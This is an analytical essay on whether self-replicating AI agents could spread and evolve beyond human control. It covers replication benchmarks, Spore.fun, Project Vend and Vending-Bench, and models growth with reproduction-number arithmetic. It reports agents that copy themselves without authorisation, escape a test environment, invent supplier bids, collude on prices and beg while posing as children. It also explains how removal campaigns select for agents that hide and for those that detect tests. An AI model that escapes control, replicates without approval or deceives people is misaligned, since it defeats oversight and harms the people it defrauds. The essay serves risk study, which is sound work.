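*Copying without approval* is necessary for implicit fitness. As long as a person decides which agents to copy, that person's judgement is part of the agents' fitness. This doesn't apply to an owner who approves every request, because that owner has given up the decision.

An agent can do the copying and still be under human control. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw* reports that in February 2026 an agent used bitcoin to rent a server and buy access to a model for a second agent. Roland Bewick, who ran the first agent, said that no human intervened. The second agent then worked on marketing for Alby, the company whose wallet software had made the payment. The people using the new agent could presumably have stopped it. It also depended on a model that neither agent owned, so the company selling access could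 have cut it off.

The worry about copying without approval is older than language models. *Evolution of Things* (2011) used the term "runaway evolution" for uncontrolled growth in a population of evolving artificial things, and called for a kill switch wherever they live among people and cannot be isolated. Others have deliberately tried to make artificial agents independent. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a self-copying program that ran on a test network in 2022, a first step towards agents that would live for themselves rather than serve as tools.

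*Control of resources* is also necessary, because whoever pays for an agent can stop paying. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They add that its hosting company can still switch it off, however much money it has, so it also needs somewhere else to run.

Control of the money may change as agents multiply. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which each copy keeps its own earnings, all copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy has its own wallet and pays the developer part of its surplus, like a tax. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the copying by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first because developers profit from them.

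An agent that stole processor time could copy itself without earning revenue, just as Tierra's parasites copied themselves without a copying routine of their own.

*Inherited variation* is necessary for a population to evolve, though not for it to grow. An agent's copies might inherit its instructions, memories and tools as well as its model. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) predicts a ratchet: dangerous tools, knowledge and permissions accumulate in a lineage and combine, because nothing selects for less capable variants. This is plausible when a benchmark rewards capability, but less convincing for agents that pay their own costs. Tierra's programs shrank because short ones took less processor time to copy, and an agent that pays for every word its model reads would also gain by dropping tools it rarely uses. The tools that remained would be those that helped the agent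 spread, and some of them might be dangerous.

*Scarcity* is not necessary for selection, as Lewontin's well-fed bacteria showed, but it speeds selection up. When agents compete for the same customers, weaker variants lose business to stronger ones and disappear instead of just growing more slowly.

Scarcity can also change an agent's behavior before any selection takes place. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a simulated grid where every step used energy and agents died when they ran out. Agents could gather energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. They had no instruction to survive.

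When energy was plentiful, the agents reproduced and shared. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of these trials, but only in 16.7% when the instructions described the situation as a game. The two Claude models never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each model probably had only a handful of trials, and the models are now old. The experiment did not breed the agents for anything, so whatever produced the attacks was already in the models.

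An owner can impose scarcity too. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on agents that ask people for $20 and claim they will shut down without it, sometimes while posing as children. The company that built them gave them a budget that shrinks with every action, and one agent had received no orders in 26 days. Begging may well be profitable under this budget, but the company wrote the rule and could change it at any time.

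Implicit fitness does not require *exposure to other agents' exploitation* either, but parasitism among agents does. Müller and colleagues say that selfish replication reliably produces cheating and parasitism even in very simple systems. However, parasites like Tierra's do not appear in Avida, because programs there cannot read one another's code by default.

For AI agents, shared tool libraries and message boards could serve the same role as Tierra's shared memory. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) identifies the critical step as the point when an agent retains information it has encountered, so that the information keeps affecting its behaviour after the source is gone. A parasite could spread this way if the stored information led its host to spend money on copies of somebody else's agent. Agents that share nothing and check everything they store would still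 compete, but they could not exploit one another this way.

The table sets these conditions beside the five properties that Rana and Singh would have regulators assess.

| Condition | Does implicit fitness require it? | Closest of Rana and Singh's properties |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without approval | Yes | Ability to copy itself or start new instances |
| Control of resources | Yes, by earning or by theft | None directly, though the system's reach includes cloud computers |
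| Inherited variation | Yes, for the population to evolve | Features that persist, and ways to vary |
| Scarcity | No, but it speeds selection | None directly, though selection by survival often implies it |
| Exposure to exploitation | No, but parasitism requires it | What the system can reach |

Rana and Singh list what selects among the variants as a separate property. Here it is a result of other changes, because selection passes from people to the environment once agents copy themselves without approval and control the resources they need to run. Rana and Singh's list also measures what a system can do more than what its owner permits. A developer's software that starts a thousand approved instances would score on the first property, and so would an agent that started them in secret.

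Their proposed limits on release deal with part of this problem. Besides the ban on agents acquiring cloud computing, they call for signed agent variants that the developer can revoke. If hosts refused to run agents with revoked signatures, the developer could still end a lineage. They also cite Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. This produces lasting variation, but only in a single agent, and a population also needs copies.

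### The reproduction number

Whether self-copying agents would spread depends on how many working copies each one makes, on average, before it stops. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for how many people one patient infects. For an agent that pays for its copies, the reproduction number is

*R* = *q* × *S* / *C*

where *q* is the probability that an attempted copy works, *S* is the agent's lifetime surplus after running costs, and *C* is the cost of one attempt. The population grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

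The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent earns $2 a day after expenses and lasts 60 days, for a lifetime surplus of $120. If each attempt to make a copy costs $80 and succeeds 80% of the time, *R* is 0.8 × 120 / 80 = 1.2. A thousand such agents would become about 6,200 after ten generations. If hosts find and shut down the agents twice as fast, each lasts 30 days, *R* falls to 0.6, and the thousand shrink to about six after ten generations.

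Even $2 a day may be too high an estimate. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents spent about $2,800 on model use in 72 hours and earned nothing.

Under the formula, an agent that exactly covers its costs has an *R* of zero, even if it runs indefinitely, because it has no surplus to pay for copies. To copy itself, an agent must make enough profit to pay for a working replacement before somebody shuts the agent down.

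Qu and colleagues express the same condition as a race, in which a lineage persists if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. In the example, each agent makes a successful copy every 50 days on average (80 / (0.8 × 2)) and lasts an average of 60 days. Dividing 60 by 50 gives 1.2 again. Defenders therefore have to bring the average lifetime below 50 days and keep it there, but they do not have to catch every agent at once.

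Anyone who takes part of the surplus can have a similar effect. If the developer taxes it at 25%, *R* drops from 1.2 to 0.9. Crowding also lowers *R*, because more agents serving the same customers each earn less. At about $1.67 a day, *R* is 1 and growth stops. After that, a variant that earns slightly more can spread only as the others decline.

The formula assumes money can buy fractions of a copy. An agent that lasts exactly 60 days can afford only one $80 attempt and ends with $40 unspent, so its true *R* is 0.8 unless its copy inherits the remainder. The result is closer to the formula if lifetimes vary or several agents share a wallet.

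*R* indicates whether a lineage could keep going without anyone's support, which becomes important once nobody is choosing what to copy. But neither a high *R* nor a rising share shows that fitness is implicit, because a herd can also grow when a farmer chooses which animals breed.

### Removal as selection for evasion

In the example, faster removal solved the problem because every agent was the same. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control of an evolving AI would select for the ability to evade that control, much as widespread antibiotic use selects for resistant bacteria.

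An experiment in Avida shows the effect in very simple programs. Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist, recounts how Charles Ofria tried to stop fast-copying mutants from taking over. Ofria moved each new mutant to a separate test environment and deleted it if it grew faster there than its parent. This worked until some mutants paused their growth in the test environment, passed the test, returned to the main population and took it over. Ofria then varied the test environment at random so that programs could not easily recognise it, but mutants that hedged their bets got past that too.

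None of these programs understood that it was in a test. Ofria deleted the ones that grew normally in the test, which left the ones that happened to pause. Rainey stresses that these programs are far simpler than current AI systems. An AI agent might also recognise a test by reasoning, without any generations of selection.

Suppose ten of the thousand illustrative agents carry a variation that hides them from hosts and costs $0.20 a day. Each nets $1.80 a day, so over 60 days their *R* is 1.08. Their share of the population shrinks at first, because the ordinary agents' *R* is 1.2. A removal campaign then halves the ordinary agents' lifetime, which cuts their *R* to 0.6, but it misses the hidden ones. After ten generations, about six ordinary agents remain and the hidden ones have grown to about 22. The campaign has cut the population by 97%, but almost four-fifths of the survivors are hidden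 and their number is rising.

Müller and colleagues say that control selects for evasion unless it is 100% effective. They are right about the direction of selection, but imperfect removal still works as long as it pushes *R* below 1 for every variant, including the ones that hide. In the example, the campaign would eventually eliminate the hidden agents too if it cut their average lifetime from 60 days to 55.

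Boudry accepts that trying to eradicate feral AIs would select for those that evade it, and that they would be hard to stamp out. He notes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he expects an arms race without an outright winner, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

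The arithmetic supports him when growth is slow. At an *R* of 1.08 the hidden agents need about nine generations to double, which gives defenders plenty of time to study them. But the result depends heavily on the agents' daily surplus. If they cleared $18 a day instead of $1.80, *R* would be 10.8 and they would multiply more than a hundredfold in two generations.

The comparison with parasites is weaker, since parasites spare their host species largely because they need them. Agents that live on fees also need customers, but agents that steal computing power need only the machines. Boudry admits one exception in nature: humans hunted several large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He replies that those animals were slow-witted, whereas feral AIs would face capable domesticated AIs. This reply is good as long as the defenders have better models and more computing power, as the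 developers do at present.

Boudry's argument is much stronger against extinction than against lasting harm. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria have not wiped out humanity, but they kill people every year. An arms race with feral agents that neither side wins could likewise cause permanent losses from fraud and theft.

### Exact copies and planned changes

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could copy itself by following a description and copying that description too. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains how evolution could begin in such a machine. A random change to the part of the description that governs copying usually produces a machine that cannot reproduce. A change to an additional part can pass to the offspring, and different kinds of machine can then compete. If the description never changes, all the offspring are alike,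 so selection cannot favor one over another.

Computers copy files almost perfectly, so an agent that copied only its original files would produce clones. These could still spread, since *R* can be 1.2 for identical agents, and do damage through numbers alone. But they would not adapt, and a method that caught one would catch the rest.

Variation could also enter in other ways. Hu and Fangting note that agents accumulate memories, alter themselves and switch to new models when old ones are retired. They report that Spore.fun's agents developed ideological differences through exposure to social media. These differences affect evolution only if an agent passes its altered memory to its copies instead of the files it started with. Developers could therefore slow evolution, even in agents that already copy themselves, by making each copy start from a fixed original.

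Agents that can plan their own changes would not have to wait for random variation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that evolvable AI could pass on traits it had acquired and improve "by design". Qu and colleagues describe how such an agent might track its profits, failures and bans, propose a change to its methods, test the change, and reverse it if the results get worse. An agent that treats bans as a fault to correct could learn to evade them within its own lifetime, whereas large numbers of bacteria must die before a resistant strain takes over.

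Planning makes comparisons with animals less reliable. Boudry gives two possible sources for a drive for dominance, direct programming and blind selection, and an agent that rewrites itself is closer to the first. It might acquire harmful traits quickly, or it might keep to its original purpose and never acquire them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* lists "intent drift", a gradual move away from the intended goals, among the risks of repeated self-updates, but says that existing studies do not establish that it happens from one update to the next. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that cannot rewrite their main objective, so they leave the question open.

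Planned variation doesn't remove selection, however. Suppose half of a population of agents plans its changes cautiously and has an *R* of 0.9, while the other half takes more risks and has an *R* of 1.1. After ten generations, 88% of the agents descend from the risk-taking half, a shift that no agent planned even though every change was deliberate.

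## How close present agents come to reproducing on their own

Spore.fun, whose agents fund themselves by issuing digital coins, is probably the closest AI agents have come to reproducing in public. After five generations, only the original agent was still running. Most other evidence covers one ability at a time, such as whether a model can copy itself or run a shop, and the tests usually use different models and rules.

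### Copying in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, breaks self-replication into four stages. A model has to obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machine and keep running there. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, includes tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

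The five top-scoring models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and stay there. A weak stage matters a lot because reproducing requires all four stages. If a single failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds 60% of the time at each stage completes all four only 13% of the time (0.6^4). The invented agent that paid for its own copies succeeded in 80% of its attempts and had $120 to spend on copies costing $80 each. At a 13% success rate, its reproduction number falls from 1.2 to about 0.2 (0.13 × 120 / 80).

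With three tries at each stage, the model would pass a stage 94% of the time and the whole chain 77% of the time. That is close to the original 80%, so the reproduction number would recover to about 1.15 (0.77 × 120 / 80). But this assumes that the extra tries cost nothing and that nobody notices the failures. AISI points out that a model in the real world would have to complete every step undetected, and each failed try gives defenders another chance to notice it.

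UK AISI explains that the benchmark tests component tasks instead of a whole replication, and uses simulated payment processors and cloud companies where possible. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that passes them all might still fail against real companies. The low scores of 2023 were therefore good evidence that models could not replicate. Scores above 60% are weaker evidence of that, but they don't show that a model would succeed.

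AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, and had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so it may understate what newer ones can do.

Models with public weights have an advantage at the first stage. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights from the developer, but one running on an open model could download them. AISI estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. An agent using an open model would therefore be less capable, but it would not depend on a company that could cut off its access.

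### Whole replications

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claims to be the first study to test self-replication from beginning to end. Developers had previously tested separate skills and reported that their models lacked the planning, creativity and persistence to complete some of them. The paper concludes that current systems have crossed the "red line" of self-replication.

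The paper is good evidence that a model can combine the steps of replication. This is compatible with AISI's doubts, which concern the opposition a model would meet outside the laboratory. A system may complete a replication that researchers have set up for it and still fail when a bank asks for identification, a cloud company closes suspicious accounts and someone is looking for it.

Müller and colleagues cite this paper in their reply to Boudry as showing self-replication "without explicit prompting". They also cite *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the machines they reached. The second paper comes closer to real conditions because the models had to overcome some resistance, but it still tests ability and does not show how long such copies would survive once people started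 removing them.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but argue that it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible. This is fair, since the first self-copier does not have to be a product of evolution. Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand, and parasites evolved from it later.

What counts as copying without a prompt is less clear. An agent might copy itself because copying helps with an assigned task, or when nothing in the task calls for it. AISI looked for spontaneous attempts and found none, but agents might still copy themselves when doing so serves a goal.

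*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests whether agents copy themselves when copying is useful. It puts them in charge of a cluster of machines that closely resembles a company's working systems, with access to files, manuals and past records. The agents get ordinary jobs, such as spreading work across machines or keeping a service running. The evaluation tracks whether an agent starts copies, how many it makes and what state they are in.

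In such a job, the owner may want some copying. If traffic doubles, starting a second instance is good administration, but starting fifty, or one outside the cluster, would be a problem. The test therefore measures restraint as well as ability. It does not measure whether an agent can support itself, because the operator supplies the machines and could switch them all off.

### Running a shop

An agent that copies itself also needs income, unless it steals what it uses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real-world test of an agent's ability to earn money. In Anthropic's San Francisco office, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop consisting of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler without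 the agent knowing.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soda that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Staff persuaded it to give discounts and free goods. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but brought them back within days. Its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid.

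Anthropic published a follow-up in December under the same title, *Project Vend* (2025). Newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools for tracking customers and costs. Losing weeks largely disappeared, and the business spread to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but made the quotes realistic.

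Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, which worked less well. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of the manager. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so one was a poor check on the other.

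The shop improved but did not support itself. Claudius could not pay for stock without a person. People also delivered the goods and stepped in when the agents ran into trouble, as when the two were ready to agree to an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids. Anthropic reports profits without saying whether they cover the cost of running the models, which an independent agent would have to pay. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

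Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. Developers select for helpfulness, but it would be a handicap among agents that pay for their own copies. A Claudius that gave away its stock could not pay for offspring, while a less generous variant could. Helpfulness could therefore disappear from such a population even if every agent started with it, much as the tumbler pigeon's short beak would disappear without fanciers to help the chicks hatch.

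Other businesses have had similar results. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in sales, not profit, from seven vending machines. In 2026 the company's founders opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff but placed large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

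### Higher earnings in simulation

Agents do much better at running simulated shops. In Vending-Bench, also from Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and deals with late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

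In February 2026, BusinessDay reported scores of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These are closing balances, which include any money the agent started with, although BusinessDay calls them profits. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. Several models competed in that run, so its result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

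A balance of $11,182 after a simulated year is at most $31 a day, about 15 times the $2 a day of the hypothetical agent whose population grew by a fifth each generation. If real agents could earn that much after paying for their models, a lack of money would not stop them from copying themselves. But simulated customers don't complain to a payment company or sue, and the real businesses that Bottleneck Labs gave to seven agents earned nothing.

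Opus 5 also reached its score partly by inventing bids from suppliers. Simulated suppliers can fall for the same trick all year, but real ones may stop answering, so the score may overstate what the same behaviour would earn outside the test.

### Births and deaths in Spore.fun

Agents with their own funds already exist, though most of their money has come from speculators. One forerunner was Terminal of Truths, an agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey began as performance art. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the agent obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen by asking for it on social media, not by selling a service, and that its coin reached a speculative value of $1 billion in December 2024.

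Spore.fun began that same month and added reproduction. Hu and Rong studied it for four months. They collected 17,214 social media posts by the original agent, traced the agents' coins and payments on the public ledger, and interviewed two of the developers. Anyone can check births and balances on the ledger, but the explanations of what went wrong come largely from the developers.

Each agent launched a cryptocurrency coin at birth and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. It ran, and kept the keys to its wallet, inside a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. When the coin's total value passed $500,000, the software created offspring. An agent that failed to reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down and transfer its remaining money to a common fund.

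Reproduction worked as designed, but it soon slowed. The offspring per agent in this table follow from Hu and Rong's count of births.

| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The reproduction number was above 1 for two generations and then fell below 1. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead, while the original agent had $114,072 in its wallet and a coin worth $1.1 million. With so few agents, one lucky launch could change any of these averages, so they are weak evidence of how a larger population would fare.

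Hu and Rong think that public excitement mattered more to the agents' early prospects than anything in their settings. Speculators rushed to buy the coins of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as they appeared. If Hu and Rong are right, the agents' features made little difference to their success, and the population changed mostly by drift.

### The creed and the record

Under Spore.fun's creed, only AI may create AI, and agents must find their own money or die. Hu and Rong observed agents communicating, paying for computing and producing offspring without a person approving each birth. The rest of the creed matched what happened less closely.

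The main difficulty was "snipers", traders and automated programs that watched the parents' wallets and bought up a new coin the moment it launched. This left ordinary buyers with nothing and the new agent without the trading it needed. Snipers wiped out an early round of launches. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven launches and keeping the one that snipers had affected least, but legitimate buyers complained. A later version launched coins in random stages and abandoned any whose early buyers looked suspicious.

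Hu and Rong compare this arms race to Tierra. The pressure was similar, since the snipers lived off the agents much as Tierra's parasites lived off their hosts. But in Tierra, resistance to parasites arose from copying errors, and the programs that had it left more copies, whereas in Spore.fun the developers wrote the defences.

The developers could also shut down any agent with a kill switch. The agents needed the social network X to attract buyers, and X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from those that use its developer tools, and can suspend automated accounts it considers manipulative. Hu and Rong therefore call the agents' independence provisional. They ask whether agents that need constant rescue are evolving in the wild or in a dangerous but carefully tended terrarium. The kill switch and the patches suggest a terrarium, although the agents dealt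 with real money and real snipers.

### What the offspring inherited

A child agent in Spore.fun received a copy of its parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posted or how it wrote its prompts. All the agents used the same language model, so the weights did not vary. The other source of difference was memory, since each agent stored the replies it received and drew on them when it wrote later posts.

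The agents Adam and Eve started with identical code, but within two weeks Adam was posting that its children should have no "human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed suggestions from the public. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and the randomness of language models, and reject conscious intent as an explanation. Marvin Tong, who led the project, then set out different rules for the agents' descendants. Adam's would launch without protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept proposals from people and set aside fixed shares of their money for running costs and for their parent.

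So a difference that arose from experience was meant to be inherited, but only after a person had written it into the rules. Darwin's breeders did something similar when they noticed a chance variation and bred from it. In a feral population, the altered memory or settings would have to reach the offspring without a person's help.

Heredity with variation is easier to find in laboratory systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but that system used a benchmark to select which agents had offspring. Spore.fun had no benchmark, but its designers still set the $500,000 threshold. Hu and Rong do not link any inherited setting to how many offspring an agent had, and they acknowledge that five generations did not produce open-ended evolution.

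### Agents that pay for their own servers

The Automaton project, whose agents stop when their wallets are empty, also removes the threshold. Bankless reports that an agent's software regularly checks the balance and cuts spending when it is low. The project's Conway Cloud rents out servers and access to models for digital currency, without requiring an account or proof of identity. Bankless notes that the agents are designed to survive rather than finish tasks, and finds this somewhat concerning.

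The project's founder, Sigil Wen, has made much larger claims. In February 2026, TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reported him saying in an interview that thousands of agents were already running on their own, upgrading themselves and using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes as they competed for revenue. This account comes from the project's promoter and not from an outside count. Even if it is accurate, using up credits shows only that the agents were spending. A population that depends on credits resembles Avida's programs, which depend on bonuses, and it would shrink when the credits stopped.

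The agents also depend on people for their machines. In the project's public code repository, Sigil wrote that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud as it expanded. Whoever controls those servers can presumably switch off the agents on them, however much money the agents have in their wallets. An agent could rent servers elsewhere, but it would then have to satisfy companies that do ask who their customers are.

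*Toward Web 4.0*, an independent survey published in May 2026, gives a more modest picture. It sorts projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. The crowded categories contain tools that check code and agents that trade within set limits. Fully independent agents that pay for themselves from their own revenue fall into one of the emptiest categories, and the survey treats them as something people envision. This category is narrower than Wen's because the agents must also help run the blockchain, so the survey does not directly refute him.

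Meanwhile, people are giving agents more power over money. AISI classified more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI models to financial tools by how much they let a model do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let models carry out transactions instead of only reading and analysing data. AISI counted what publishers offered and did not check whether the tools worked as described, so the trend is better evidence that people are willing to give models this power than that models are using it.

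Agents can also obtain resources without paying. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models used computers without permission when they broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had started those agents for an evaluation, and the attack does not show that they produced a line of descendants that inherited their changes.

### Competition for scarce resources

Simulations of competing agents show what behaviour scarcity might favour. In Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, some models attacked a neighbour when energy ran short. The August run of Vending-Bench tested competition for customers. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run rival vending machines on the same simulated San Francisco street for a year. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms.

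According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents began to coordinate their prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Such a deal is fragile. Suppose two machines share 100 customers a day and make $1 on each sale at the agreed price, so each earns $50. If one cuts its price by 20 cents and attracts 80 customers, it earns $64 and the other earns $20. If both cut their prices, each earns $40. Each machine therefore earns more by cutting its price, whatever the other does. If earnings paid for copies, variants that broke the deal would spread, even though a street full of them would earn less than a street of machines that kept it.

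Breaking the deal harms the other machine, but customers pay less, and the agreement itself was at their expense. Inventing supplier bids is a clearer case of a potentially selfish trait, because the agent gains and the supplier loses.

The simulation did not select for this behaviour, because the agents did not reproduce. In the February test, Andon Labs told the agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance after a year, so those that acted ruthlessly were pursuing a measure of success that Andon Labs had set. Still, these tests show that capable models already have behaviours that implicit fitness could favour, so a population might not need many generations to acquire them.

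### The conditions met so far

In this table, "in the wild" means outside a test and with real money. Spore.fun counts as "in the wild" because its agents traded with the public, although its developers kept a kill switch.

| Condition | Met in tests? | Met in the wild? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without approval | Yes, in simplified settings with machines that researchers supply | In part: Spore.fun's software created offspring by itself, under a rule that its developers wrote |
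| Control of resources | In part: agents earn well in simulated shops, but people approved purchases in Anthropic's real one | In part: agents hold wallets and pay for computing, but others own the servers and platforms |
| Inherited variation | Yes, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a benchmark decides which agents have offspring | In part: Spore.fun's offspring inherited altered settings, with no sign that these affected their success |
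| Scarcity | Yes, in grid worlds and in Vending-Bench | Yes: Spore.fun's agents needed buyers before a deadline |
| Exposure to exploitation | Yes: rival agents in Vending-Bench broke a price agreement | Yes, by snipers and by trolls who filled agents' memories with insults, but not by other self-copying agents |
| All of these in one lineage, without human rescue | No | No |
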